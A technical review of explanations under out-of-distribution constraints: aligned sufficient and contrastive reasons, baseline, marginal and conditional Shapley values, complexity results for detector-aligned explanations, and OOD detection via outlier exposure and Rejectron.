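A perfect context indicator excludes (1,0) and (0,1). Fixing x<sub>1</sub> = 1 then leaves only (1,1), so x<sub>1</sub> alone is a sufficient reason, and so is x<sub>2</sub> alone. The indicator makes contrastive reasons larger, where a contrastive reason is a set of features whose change can flip the decision. Changing either feature is enough without the indicator, but both must change with it, because (0,0) is the only other input left.

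The table shows what happens when the context indicator accepts too much or too little.

| Inputs accepted | Smallest sufficient reasons | Smallest contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (1,1): correct | x<sub>1</sub> alone, or x<sub>2</sub> alone | both features |
| All four: no detector | both features | x<sub>1</sub> alone, or x<sub>2</sub> alone |
| (0,0), (1,1), (1,0): too much | x<sub>2</sub> alone | x<sub>2</sub> alone |
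| (1,1): too little | no features needed | none exists |

If the indicator wrongly accepts (1,0), x<sub>2</sub> becomes the only single-feature reason, although the model treats the two features identically. If it wrongly rejects (0,0), the explanation is empty, as if the model gave 1 for every input. Accepting more inputs never makes the smallest sufficient reason smaller and never makes the smallest contrastive reason larger. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) reports the same pattern in experiments with inferred constraints on which feature combinations are possible, and describes inferring those constraints as a major difficulty.

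With images, even a very rare mistake can matter. Suppose that three pixels of a 10-by-10 picture are an aligned sufficient reason for the label "0". Fixing them leaves 2<sup>97</sup> possible pictures. A detector that wrongly accepted one in a billion billion of these would accept about 160 billion. If the classifier labeled even one of those "1", it would invalidate the reason. Some of the pictures are also near-OOD because they share pixels with a real one, and detectors do worst on near-OOD inputs.

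A perfect detector can create a different problem by allowing explanations that cite features the model never uses. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) considers a model that outputs 1 exactly when x<sub>1</sub> is 0, with data in which (1,0) never occurs. For the input (0,0), "x<sub>2</sub> is 0" is an aligned sufficient reason because x<sub>1</sub> must then be 0 as well, even though the model ignores x<sub>2</sub>.

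A decision can have many of these superfluous reasons. Suppose a model uses only one of 21 features, and in real data that feature is 1 exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are 1. If all the features are 1, any ten of the other 20 form a sufficient reason, so the decision has 184,756 superfluous reasons and one useful one.

Cooper and Amgoud address this by preferring reasons that apply to more of the possible inputs. "x<sub>1</sub> is 0" applies to (0,0) and (0,1), while "x<sub>2</sub> is 0" applies only to (0,0), so their rule discards the second reason as superfluous. But when two features are always equal, a reason based on either one applies to the same inputs, so the rule can't show which feature the model uses.

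### Dividing the credit

Shapley values raise the same problem in numerical form. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are known. With n features, the credit for feature i is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. This is the average amount by which the output changes when feature i becomes known, over every order in which the features could become known.

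The formula leaves open what v(S) should be when some features are unknown. Three answers are common:

- Baseline: v(S) = f(x<sub>S</sub>; b<sub>rest</sub>), where the unknown features come from a fixed reference input b.
- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x<sub>S</sub>; X<sub>rest</sub>)], which averages over reference inputs X drawn from the data.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub>], which averages only over inputs that agree with x on the known features.

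The baseline and marginal versions can combine features that never occur together, while the conditional version uses only real combinations. The table compares the credit for x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> at the input (1,1), using the earlier example of two equal features, with (0,0) and (1,1) equally common. It also includes a second model that outputs x<sub>1</sub> and ignores x<sub>2</sub>, and so agrees with the first model on all real data.

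| Model | Baseline (0,0) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x<sub>1</sub> only | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The baseline credits add up to 1 because they account for the difference from an output of 0, while the others account for the difference from the average output of 0.5. Only the conditional version gives credit to x<sub>2</sub>, which the model doesn't use.

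In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, an unused feature receives half the credit in the same way. In nearly all of the data, x is 1 and y is either 1 or 2, equally often. In rare cases, both are 5. The model outputs y<sup>2</sup>, which averages about 2.5. For the input (5,5), knowing either feature is enough to determine that the output is 25. The feature learned first therefore gets the full difference of 22.5, and averaging over both orders gives each feature 11.25. With (1,1) as the baseline, y would get 24 and x nothing. Likewise, the seven unused features in the diabetes model get credit under the conditional method but none under the baseline method.

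*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) puts a detector directly into the formula as a compromise between the marginal and conditional versions. In the simplest case, its v(S) is the marginal average over only the altered inputs that the detector accepts. The paper reports that this v(S) depends much less on correlations between features than the conditional version does. In the two-feature example, however, a perfect detector rejects (1,0) and (0,1), so the result matches the conditional one, and the unused x<sub>2</sub> still gets 0.25. A detector that wrongly accepted (1,0) would give x<sub>2</sub> all of the credit in the "x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>" model.

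*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes another compromise, which multiplies the model's output by the density of the altered input so that unlikely inputs count for less. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product rather than the model. If the features are independent standard Gaussians and the model outputs exp(x<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>/2), multiplying by the density cancels x<sub>1</sub>, so the only feature the model uses gets no credit.

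### Should an explanation stay on the data?

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues argue for conditional over marginal credit in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (2021). They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of people, but the marginal credit for sex fell to zero. The conditional credit was similar for both networks. It is therefore much easier to hide a model's bias when the explanation uses marginal credit.

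Another experiment tested explanations on artificial data where the right answer was known. Each data point had 20 features, all noisy copies of one hidden value. In the outliers, the first five features had the opposite sign from the rest. A standard outlier detector separated outliers from normal points perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the most credit. Marginal explanations failed a quarter of the time with the least noise and two thirds of the time with the most. Conditional explanations failed far less often. The marginal method combines features from different points, and combining two normal points with opposite signs creates an outlier.

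This is strong evidence against the marginal version for that task. The census result is harder to interpret because conditional credit for sex shows only that the model's outputs vary with sex. A model that used only a correlated feature, such as occupation, could produce the same credit. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor would wrongly conclude from such credit that a model uses a forbidden feature.

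Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They illustrate this with two experiments:

- A model predicted which borrowers would default on a loan. Chen and colleagues let each applicant change the features with the most credit to their average values. Following the marginal credits lowered the predicted risk much faster than following the conditional ones.
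- They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. The conditional credits identified more of the 40 genes than the marginal ones did.

The loan experiment was bound to favour the marginal version because its model was linear on the log-odds scale. In a linear model, a feature's marginal credit is β<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub>), where β<sub>i</sub> is the feature's weight and μ<sub>i</sub> its average. The output falls by exactly this amount when the feature moves to its average. The experiment also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others.

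Still, it seems right that whether an explanation should avoid OOD inputs depends on its purpose. An applicant who asks what the bank's formula would do with a different income wants to know about the formula, even if few real applicants have that combination of features. A scientist looking for relevant genes cares little about which of several correlated genes the model used. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) is stricter and holds that using any OOD input invalidates an explanation. But it applies this rule when the aim is to understand the model on the data it operates on, so it doesn't really conflict with Chen and colleagues' view. An explanation method needs a detector, or some substitute for one, when the question is about the model's behaviour on real inputs.

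### Estimating the missing features

One alternative is to estimate the conditional averages directly. With 14 features there are 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 sets S, and for most of them few or no training examples match the input exactly.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares six approaches. The simplest ignores the dependence between features, which gives the marginal version. Three others average over similar training examples, assume a distribution such as a Gaussian, or train a generative model to fill in the missing features. The last two use regression to predict the output from the known features without estimating their distribution, with either a separate model for each set of known features or a single model for all sets. The paper recommends assuming a distribution if the builder knows roughly what form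 it takes. Otherwise, it recommends either a generative model or a regression model similar to the model being explained.

Vapnik's advice to solve the specific problem directly worked well in Frye and colleagues' experiments. On a survey of drug use, they calculated that the lowest possible squared error was 0.0436. Direct regression had an error of 0.0441, compared with 0.0536 for a generative model and 0.0634 for a method that ignored dependence between features. Regression also needed about a tenth as many runs of the model being explained, but they had to train a new regression for each model.

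Tabular foundation models can avoid this training because they learn from many datasets in advance. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) tested TabPFN, a model trained on over 100 million artificial datasets. It takes examples as input and predicts without further training. The table shows squared errors and running times on measurements of shellfish (Abalone, eight features) and wines (11 features). Even a perfect method would have some error, because the known features don't fully determine the output.

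| Method | Abalone, error | Abalone, time | Wine, error | Wine, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring dependence | 9.144 | 4 minutes | 0.145 | 4 hours |
| Generative model | 1.180 | 12 hours | 0.093 | 6 hours |
| Random forest for each set | 1.259 | 2.5 hours | 0.071 | 9 hours |
| TabPFN for each set | 1.142 | 4 minutes | 0.129 | 29 minutes |

TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the other methods on ordinary processors, so their running times are not directly comparable. On Abalone, whose measurements are strongly correlated, TabPFN was the most accurate method and among the fastest. On the wine data, its error was 80% higher than that of the random forests and not much lower than the error from ignoring dependence, so Olsen and Christensen's description of it as slightly worse than tree-based methods seems too generous. The model being explained was itself a random forest, whose output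 jumps from one value to another, and TabPFN does better on smooth models. On census data with 14 features, TabPFN had an error of 0.029 after about three days, compared with 0.026 after 35 days for the best tree-based method. A quicker version of TabPFN reached 0.029 in 11 hours.

Taufiq and colleagues say that training a single regression model for all sets is even harder than training the model it explains. This resembles the claim that modelling the features is often harder than prediction, but they don't test it. The difficulty here comes mostly from computing time and sample size. Unlike someone building a detector, someone estimating these averages has directly relevant normal data and needs no assumptions about what OOD inputs look like.

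### Using explanations to detect OOD inputs

Explanations can also be used to build a detector. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the size of an explanation as an OOD score. The explanation is a set of pixels chosen so that small changes to all the other pixels provably can't change the label. It is a sufficient reason restricted to small changes, and it needs no detector.

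For a classifier of handwritten digits, explanations tended to include more pixels when the image was OOD than when it was a digit. Explanation size separated digits from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.93 and from traffic signs with 0.98, both better than the softmax score. These are far-OOD images, and the test used only 300 of each kind. Computing an explanation took an average of 42 seconds per digit, while the softmax score is available as soon as the classifier has run. A large explanation can also mean that the classifier has mislabelled a normal image. In another digit classifier, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correctly labelled digits and 399 for mislabelled ones.

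## How much harder does a detector make it to compute an explanation?

Suppose a builder already has a good detector and wants aligned explanations, which take into account only the inputs the detector accepts. Amir and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, computing these explanations is at least as hard as computing explanations of the detector itself. A computer may answer a question about a small decision tree almost instantly, but the same question can become computationally intractable when a neural network serves as the detector.

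### Three questions about a decision

Amir and colleagues consider models whose features are all 0 or 1. They study three questions about the decision on an input x:

- Minimum change: can changing at most k features change the decision?
- Minimum sufficient reason: does the decision have a sufficient reason with at most k features?
- Counting completions: if certain features keep their values, how many ways of filling in the others change the decision?

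In the aligned versions, only altered inputs that the detector accepts count.

Complexity theory sorts questions like these into classes:

- P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time.
- NP contains the questions for which someone can quickly verify a "yes", given the right evidence. For minimum change, the evidence is an altered input. To check it, one counts the changed features and runs the classifier and the detector.
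- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>, contains questions of the form "is there an A such that every B passes a quick test?" A minimum sufficient reason is a set of features (A) such that every accepted way of filling in the rest (B) preserves the decision. Knowing the set is not enough for a quick check, because the number of ways to fill in the rest can be astronomical.
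- #P contains counting problems, which ask how many pieces of valid evidence exist.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most theorists believe each class on this list is harder than the one before, but nobody has proved it.

The difficulty also depends on k. A 10-by-10 black and white picture has only 166,750 altered versions with at most three changed pixels, so a computer can test them all. With up to 20 changed pixels, there are about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Sufficient reasons are harder to check exhaustively even when k is 3, because fixing one set of three pixels leaves 2<sup>97</sup> pictures to test.

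### From explaining a detector to explaining a classifier

Amir and colleagues' first theorem is that aligned explanations are at least as hard to compute as ordinary ones if the class of detectors includes one that accepts every input. With that detector, an aligned question is the same as an ordinary one.

The second theorem concerns the detector's own complexity. Suppose someone wants to explain the output of a function g, which belongs to the detector's class, on an input x. They have a program that computes only aligned explanations. They can use it as follows:

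1. Take a classifier f that outputs 1 for x and 0 for every other input.
2. Take a detector π that accepts exactly the inputs on which g's output differs from g(x). This is either g or its negation.
3. Run the program on f, π and x.

The classifier's decision on every other input differs from its decision on x, so an altered input counts exactly when it changes the output of g. The answers to all three questions are therefore the same as for g alone. A fast program for computing aligned explanations would also quickly explain any g in the detector's class.

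This argument requires the detector's class to contain the negation of each of its members, and the classifier's class to contain functions that output 1 on exactly one input. The printed theorem swaps these two conditions, but the proof uses them as stated here. Decision diagrams, neural networks and perceptrons (which output 1 when a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold) satisfy both conditions.

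In the proof, π rejects x, which is odd because x is the input being explained. With neural networks, π can easily be made to accept x as well without changing any of the answers.

A more natural example leads to the same conclusion. Let the classifier read only the first bit, which is 0 in x. The detector accepts every input that starts with 0, but accepts an input that starts with 1 only if the remaining bits make a given logical formula true. A small network can check this. An accepted input that changes the decision exists only if some assignment of bits makes the formula true, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete. So aligned explanations can be intractable even for a tree with two leaves.

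The same example applies to sufficient reasons that are minimal only in that no feature can be dropped. Without a detector, finding one for a decision tree is easy, because an algorithm can start with all features fixed and try to release them one at a time, checking the leaves after each step. With the puzzle detector, the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so even this weaker task is intractable in general.

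### How much changes with a neural detector

The third theorem shows that if the classifier and detector both run in polynomial time and at least one is a neural network, computing aligned explanations is in the same complexity class as computing ordinary explanations of a neural network. A neural network can simulate any Boolean circuit without being much larger, so neural networks are already as hard to explain as any polynomial-time model.

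The table compares ordinary explanations with explanations aligned by a neural detector. The results without a detector come from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020).

| Question | Decision diagram, no detector | Decision diagram, neural detector | Perceptron, no detector | Perceptron, neural detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
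| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete | P | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

If the classifier is itself a neural network, the three questions are already NP-complete, Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete and #P-complete, and adding a detector doesn't move them to a harder class. The added difficulty affects people who chose a simple classifier because it was easy to explain.

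### Absorbing the detector into the classifier

Sometimes the classifier f and the detector π belong to the same class of models. Amir and colleagues call a class self-aligned if, for any f and π in it, one can quickly build a single model g in the class whose ordinary explanations match the explanations of f aligned by π.

g gives every input that π rejects the same label as x, so a rejected input never counts as a change. This makes g "f or not π" when f(x) = 1, and "f and π" when f(x) = 0. In the earlier example with two features that always agree, f outputs 1 only for (1,1), and π accepts only (0,0) and (1,1). To explain the decision on (1,1), we use the g that outputs 1 for everything except (0,0), which is "x<sub>1</sub> or x<sub>2</sub>". Either feature alone is a sufficient reason for this g, which matches the aligned answer.

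The only use for g is computing explanations. It depends on the label of the input being explained, and its output doesn't show whether an input is OOD, so g is not the single model that Amir and colleagues suggest practitioners might train to do both jobs.

Neural networks are self-aligned because an extra layer can combine the outputs of two networks into one. Decision trees are self-aligned too, because a copy of one tree can be attached to each leaf of another. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each give a combined tree with at most a million. Minimum change and counting therefore stay in P when both the classifier and the detector are trees. But the detector may have to be huge. For example, a tree that recognises even parity on 20 bits needs 1,048,576 leaves. A small network could replace it, but fast explanations would no longer be guaranteed.

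Amir and colleagues also claim that free binary decision diagrams, in which branches can merge, are self-aligned, but this appears to be wrong. Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, show that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can join two such diagrams with "and", or test whether one implies the other. The proof by Amir and colleagues joins the diagrams and then deletes repeated tests of the same feature. This works for trees, where only one path leads to each test. In a diagram, paths that assign the feature different values can meet at the same repeated test, so no single deletion is right for all of them.

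The claim itself is also false unless P = NP. With no limit on the number of changes, aligned minimum change is the problem of deciding whether any accepted input has a different label from x. Such an input exists exactly when "π accepts" does not imply "f gives the label of x", so a fast algorithm for aligned minimum change would also test implication between diagrams. Ordinary minimum change is in P for these diagrams. If they were self-aligned, the aligned version would be in P too, and so would testing implication.

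### Two weighted sums

For a perceptron without a detector, minimum change is easy to compute. Changing a feature moves the weighted sum by a fixed amount, so it is best to change the features that move the sum furthest toward the threshold. If the detector is also a perceptron, the changed input must also keep a second weighted sum on the correct side of the detector's threshold.

Suppose five features have weights 3, 5, 6, 9 and 12, and all of them are 1 in x, so the sum is 35. The classifier outputs 1 if the sum is at most 24, and the detector accepts inputs whose sum is at least 24. Without the detector, setting the feature with weight 12 to 0 changes the output to 1, because the sum falls to 23. But the detector rejects that input. For the classifier to output 1 on an input the detector accepts, the sum must be exactly 24, and the only way to get there from x is to set the features with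 weights 5 and 6 to 0.

In general, this means choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total, which is the NP-complete subset-sum problem. Amir and colleagues use subset-sum to prove that aligned minimum change is NP-complete for perceptrons. Ordinary minimum change for perceptrons is in P, so perceptrons are not self-aligned unless P = NP.

However, subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits. For example, the possible sums of a classifier with 100 features and 8-bit weights span a range of about 25,500. A program can go through the features one at a time and record the highest detector sum possible for each number of changes and each classifier sum. This takes about 100 × 100 × 25,500 = 255 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

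*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar contrast for models that vote. Explanations are intractable to compute for just two linear models, but tractable for a small number of decision trees. For a large number of trees, they are intractable even if each tree is tiny. By the argument about explaining g, explanations aligned by a large random forest are also intractable in the worst case.

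### What the theorems assume

These results assume that the builder already has a detector, and the third theorem requires it to run in polynomial time. Deciding whether one input is OOD is therefore easy by assumption. The hard part is searching through a huge number of altered inputs, so the results don't show that OOD detection itself is computationally hard.

Amir and colleagues prove that aligned explanations are hard to compute if the detector comes from a class of models that is hard to explain. The detector's accuracy doesn't matter, because a bad neural detector can make the computation just as difficult as a good one. They also argue that aligned explanations may be much harder to compute than ordinary ones because detection is hard, but the learnability results they cite don't show this. That argument depends on the "often harder" conjecture, in the form that detectors require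 a more expressive class of models than classifiers do.

The theorems also describe the worst case over a class, so explanations can be much easier to compute for particular detectors. If the classifier reads the first bit and normal strings have even parity, the minimum change is always two bits, the first and any other, so no search is needed even if the detector is a neural network.

Some detectors make explanations easier to compute. If a detector accepts only the 1,000 inputs on a list, minimum change and counting take one pass through the list, even if the classifier is a neural network. Finding a minimum sufficient reason means finding the fewest features that distinguish x from every listed input with a different label. This is still NP-complete, but no longer at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. With so few inputs, however, a handful of pixels may distinguish x from all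 the others, whatever the model computes, so the explanation would depend more on the list than on the model.

An approximate answer can also be enough. Without a detector, the builder can sample 10,000 random completions and estimate the share that changes the decision with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. If a detector accepts only one completion in a billion billion, random sampling would almost never find an accepted one. The builder would need another way to generate normal completions, such as a generative model.

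The intractability claims assume that P ≠ NP, which is unproved. They don't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that certain satisfiability problems need exponential time. P ≠ NP alone would still allow algorithms for those problems that are slower than polynomial but faster than exponential. If P = NP, the minimum change and minimum sufficient reason problems would be in P for every detector that runs in polynomial time, but counting might still be hard.

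### Shapley values under different distributions

Shapley values don't quite fit this framework. The conditional version depends on how common each input is, and a detector that only accepts or rejects inputs doesn't provide that information. But here too, the difficulty of computing the explanation can depend more on the distribution than on the model.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that when features are independent, computing exact Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. The Shapley formula needs only the total of v(S) over all sets S of each size. Making the feature values in x more likely by an adjustable amount z turns the average output, suitably scaled, into a polynomial in z with those totals as its coefficients. With n features, computing the average output at n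 + 1 different values of z gives enough equations to solve for the totals.

The average output of a decision tree is easy to compute by adding up the leaves' outputs weighted by their probabilities. It is also easy to compute for linear regression and random forests. For logistic regression, computing the average output is #P-hard, even if every input is equally likely.

Van den Broeck and colleagues then replace independence with a naive Bayes distribution, in which all the other features depend on one feature, X<sub>0</sub>, and are independent of each other once X<sub>0</sub> is known. Deciding whether a Shapley value exceeds a given number is then NP-hard, even for a model that just outputs X<sub>0</sub>. If the features were independent, X<sub>0</sub> would get all the credit for this model's output, and the calculation would be a single subtraction.

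The reason is similar to the one for perceptrons. When only some of the other features are known, the probability that X<sub>0</sub> is 1 depends on a sum with one term for each known feature. The Shapley formula combines these probabilities over all possible sets of known features. If the terms are large, each probability is close to 0 or 1, so the formula comes close to counting the sets whose terms add up to more than some threshold.

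Computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard even when the training data itself is the distribution, although the model's average output then takes only one pass through the data to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm for decision trees, can't be corrected to compute exact conditional values in polynomial time. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024) report in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* that other researchers have shown TreeSHAP computes the marginal version.

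These hardness results all concern exact values. In the naive Bayes example, v(S) is easy to compute for any one set S, so a builder can approximate the explanation by averaging over random orders of the features. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, 10,000 orders give a standard error of at most 0.01, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

### Distributions and explanations that stay manageable

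Exact Shapley values can be tractable even when features are correlated. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that they take polynomial time for decision trees and some other models if the distribution is Markovian, meaning that each feature depends directly only on the one before it. Once a feature is known, the features before it give no further information about those after it, so an algorithm can work along the sequence without considering every set of features separately. In a naive Bayes distribution, by contrast, every known feature affects what we can infer about an unknown X<sub>0</sub>.

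The proof assumes that every transition from one feature value to the next has a positive probability, so an input can be very unlikely but not impossible. This allows two features that agree 99.9% of the time, but not two that always agree. The result also suits data with a natural order, such as text, better than pictures, where each pixel has neighbours in several directions.

Researchers have since extended these results to hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state influences the features, and to baseline and marginal Shapley values, according to *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025). That paper adds more expressive models and distributions. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) considers other ways of dividing credit and finds that some can be easier to compute than the model's average output. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes provable bounds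 on the Shapley values of neural networks, but for the marginal version, which still mixes features from different inputs.

Another option is to explain the model as a whole rather than a single decision. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) call a set of features sufficient for an input x if the model gives the same label, with at least a chosen probability, to another input drawn from the distribution that shares those features with x. This is the local version, and the global version averages the probability over all inputs x. Both use only inputs that the distribution can produce, so neither needs a separate detector.

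The local version is hard partly because fixing more features can lower the probability of getting the same label. Suppose two binary features give four equally likely inputs, and the model outputs 0 only for (1,0). For the input (1,1), that probability is 75% with nothing fixed, 50% with the first feature fixed and 100% with both fixed. An algorithm that drops features one at a time can therefore stop too early. Fixing more features never lowers the global average, which here rises from 62.5% to 75% to 100%.

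Testing the features one at a time is therefore enough to find a global reason from which no feature can be dropped. Bassan and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks, if a fixed dataset serves as the distribution. Finding a local reason of this kind is still NP-hard. A bank could therefore efficiently find a set of features that usually determines its model's decisions, but that set would not explain why the model rejected a particular applicant.

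## What extra information makes detection easier?

With only normal data, a builder has to make untestable assumptions about OOD inputs. Extra information can replace some of these assumptions. It might be examples of outliers, unlabelled inputs from the place where the system will run, batches of inputs that share a source, or a model that someone else trained on much broader data. Using unlabelled inputs can take a lot of computing time.

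### Training on example outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to be unsure about a large collection of unrelated examples. If the classifier gives probability f<sub>k</sub>(x) to class k out of K, the training loss is

average of −log f<sub>y</sub>(x) over ID examples + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> log f<sub>k</sub>(x′) over outliers x′.

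The first term is the usual one, and the second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, 1/K. For the two CIFAR datasets and the house-number dataset, the outliers were small photographs from the web. The table shows the AUROC of the softmax score, averaged over OOD datasets that the researchers did not use in training.

| ID data | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
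|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 | 0.665 | 0.906 |

Outlier exposure also helped a PixelCNN++ density model trained on CIFAR-10. The model had assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to its own training data. Outlier exposure raised its AUROC for detecting those images from 0.158 to 0.758.

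The benefit of training on outliers depends heavily on which outliers are used. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy images, the classifier learned to recognise the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. Images from a generative network raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 only from 0.881 to 0.896, while real photographs from the web raised it to 0.972. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A random 50,000 of the web photographs worked almost as well as the full collection, but a CIFAR-100 classifier trained against the ten classes of CIFAR-10 hardly improved.

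### What a classifier learns from outliers

The most direct way to use outliers is to train a second classifier to tell them from ID data. Suppose that a share q of the training examples at x are ID, and that the classifier says "ID" with probability p. Its average loss there is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = q. If half of all the training examples are ID, q/(1 − q) equals p<sub>in</sub>(x)/p<sub>out</sub>(x), the ratio of the ID density to the outlier density. The classifier therefore ranks inputs by this ratio, as in the reduction by Steinwart and colleagues.

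If the OOD inputs in use have a different density p<sub>new</sub>, the best score would be p<sub>in</sub>/p<sub>new</sub>. The classifier has instead learned

p<sub>in</sub>/p<sub>out</sub> = (p<sub>in</sub>/p<sub>new</sub>) × (p<sub>new</sub>/p<sub>out</sub>).

The second factor is large where the new inputs are common and the training outliers were rare, so the classifier can score unfamiliar outliers as more normal than in-distribution data.

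For example, let the normal inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the training outliers follow the same curve centred on 4. The log of the ratio is 8 − 4x, so smaller values of x always score as more normal. The score has an AUROC of 0.998 against outliers around 4, but only 0.002 against outliers around −4. If the training outliers were instead spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 5, the score would fall with distance from 0 in both directions, and its AUROC would be 0.995 against either group. Varied training outliers help because they leave fewer places where p<sub>out</sub> is very small.

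Several popular methods turn out to estimate the same two quantities. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call them p(i | x), the probability that x is ID rather than a training outlier, and p(y | x, i), the probability of class y if x is ID. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the energy score estimates p(i | x) after training on outliers, and so does a classifier with an extra class for outliers. Outlier exposure combines the two quantities:

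f<sub>y</sub>(x) = p(i | x) p(y | x, i) + (1 − p(i | x))/K.

The table gives the share of OOD images that each of these methods accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The ID data was CIFAR-10, and the training outliers came from OpenImages, a large and varied photo collection.

| Detector | OpenImages (new images) | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no outliers | 63.7% | 47.9% | 60.4% |
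| ID-or-outlier classifier | 0.04% | 4.7% | 77.5% |
| Extra class, highest probability of a known class | 1.7% | 7.5% | 55.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 3.5% | 9.6% | 54.1% |

The ID-or-outlier classifier is almost perfect on new images from the collection it trained on, but on CIFAR-100 it is worse than a plain classifier that never trained on outliers. Adding the class probabilities makes the score depend less on the choice of outliers. But when Bitterwolf and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the ID data and tested on CIFAR-10, every method that trained on OpenImages accepted more OOD images than the plain classifier did. Training on outliers therefore helps much more reliably with far-OOD inputs than near-OOD ones.

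Combining the two quantities can also hide a difference that a detector could learn from the outliers. Suppose a classifier identifies which of K countries issued a one-euro coin, and half of its photographs show the common side, which is the same for every country. The correct output for those photographs is a probability of 1/K for each country, which is also what outlier exposure teaches the classifier to output for poker chips. Its output then can't distinguish the common side of a coin from a poker chip, although an extra "outlier" class could easily do so. For this reason, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend combining the highest probability of a known class with either an extra outlier class or a separate ID-or-outlier output on the same network.

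### Unlabelled inputs from the place of use

A builder may have no known outliers but many unlabelled inputs from the system's users. Some of these will be normal and some may be OOD, without the builder knowing which. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove that these extra inputs are enough for a guarantee against any test distribution, if the system may decline to answer.

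In this setup, P is the training distribution and Q is the test distribution. The system has labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q. It must rarely mislabel an input from Q or reject an input from P. It may reject any number of inputs from Q, because sometimes it should reject nearly all of them.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier h on the labelled examples.
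2. Look for another rule in the same class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The correct rule also agrees with h on every training example. If h were still wrong on many accepted test inputs, step 2 would find the correct rule or one that disagrees with h at least as often, so the algorithm would not stop. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it is unlikely to reject many new inputs from P.

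Seeing the unlabelled test inputs helps a system decide which ones to reject. Suppose the correct rule answers "yes" only inside some unknown interval, and all the training examples are "no". The interval must then fit inside a gap between neighbouring examples. The system can reject the inputs in every gap that contains more than 10 of the 1,000 test inputs and answer "no" to the rest. It makes at most 10 mistakes, because the interval lies in a single gap. Without the test inputs, the system could not tell which gaps contained many of them, and an attacker who found one mistake could repeat it indefinitely.

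For a class of VC dimension d and n examples of each kind, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the error on Q is at most 2ε and the rejection rate on P is at most ε, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

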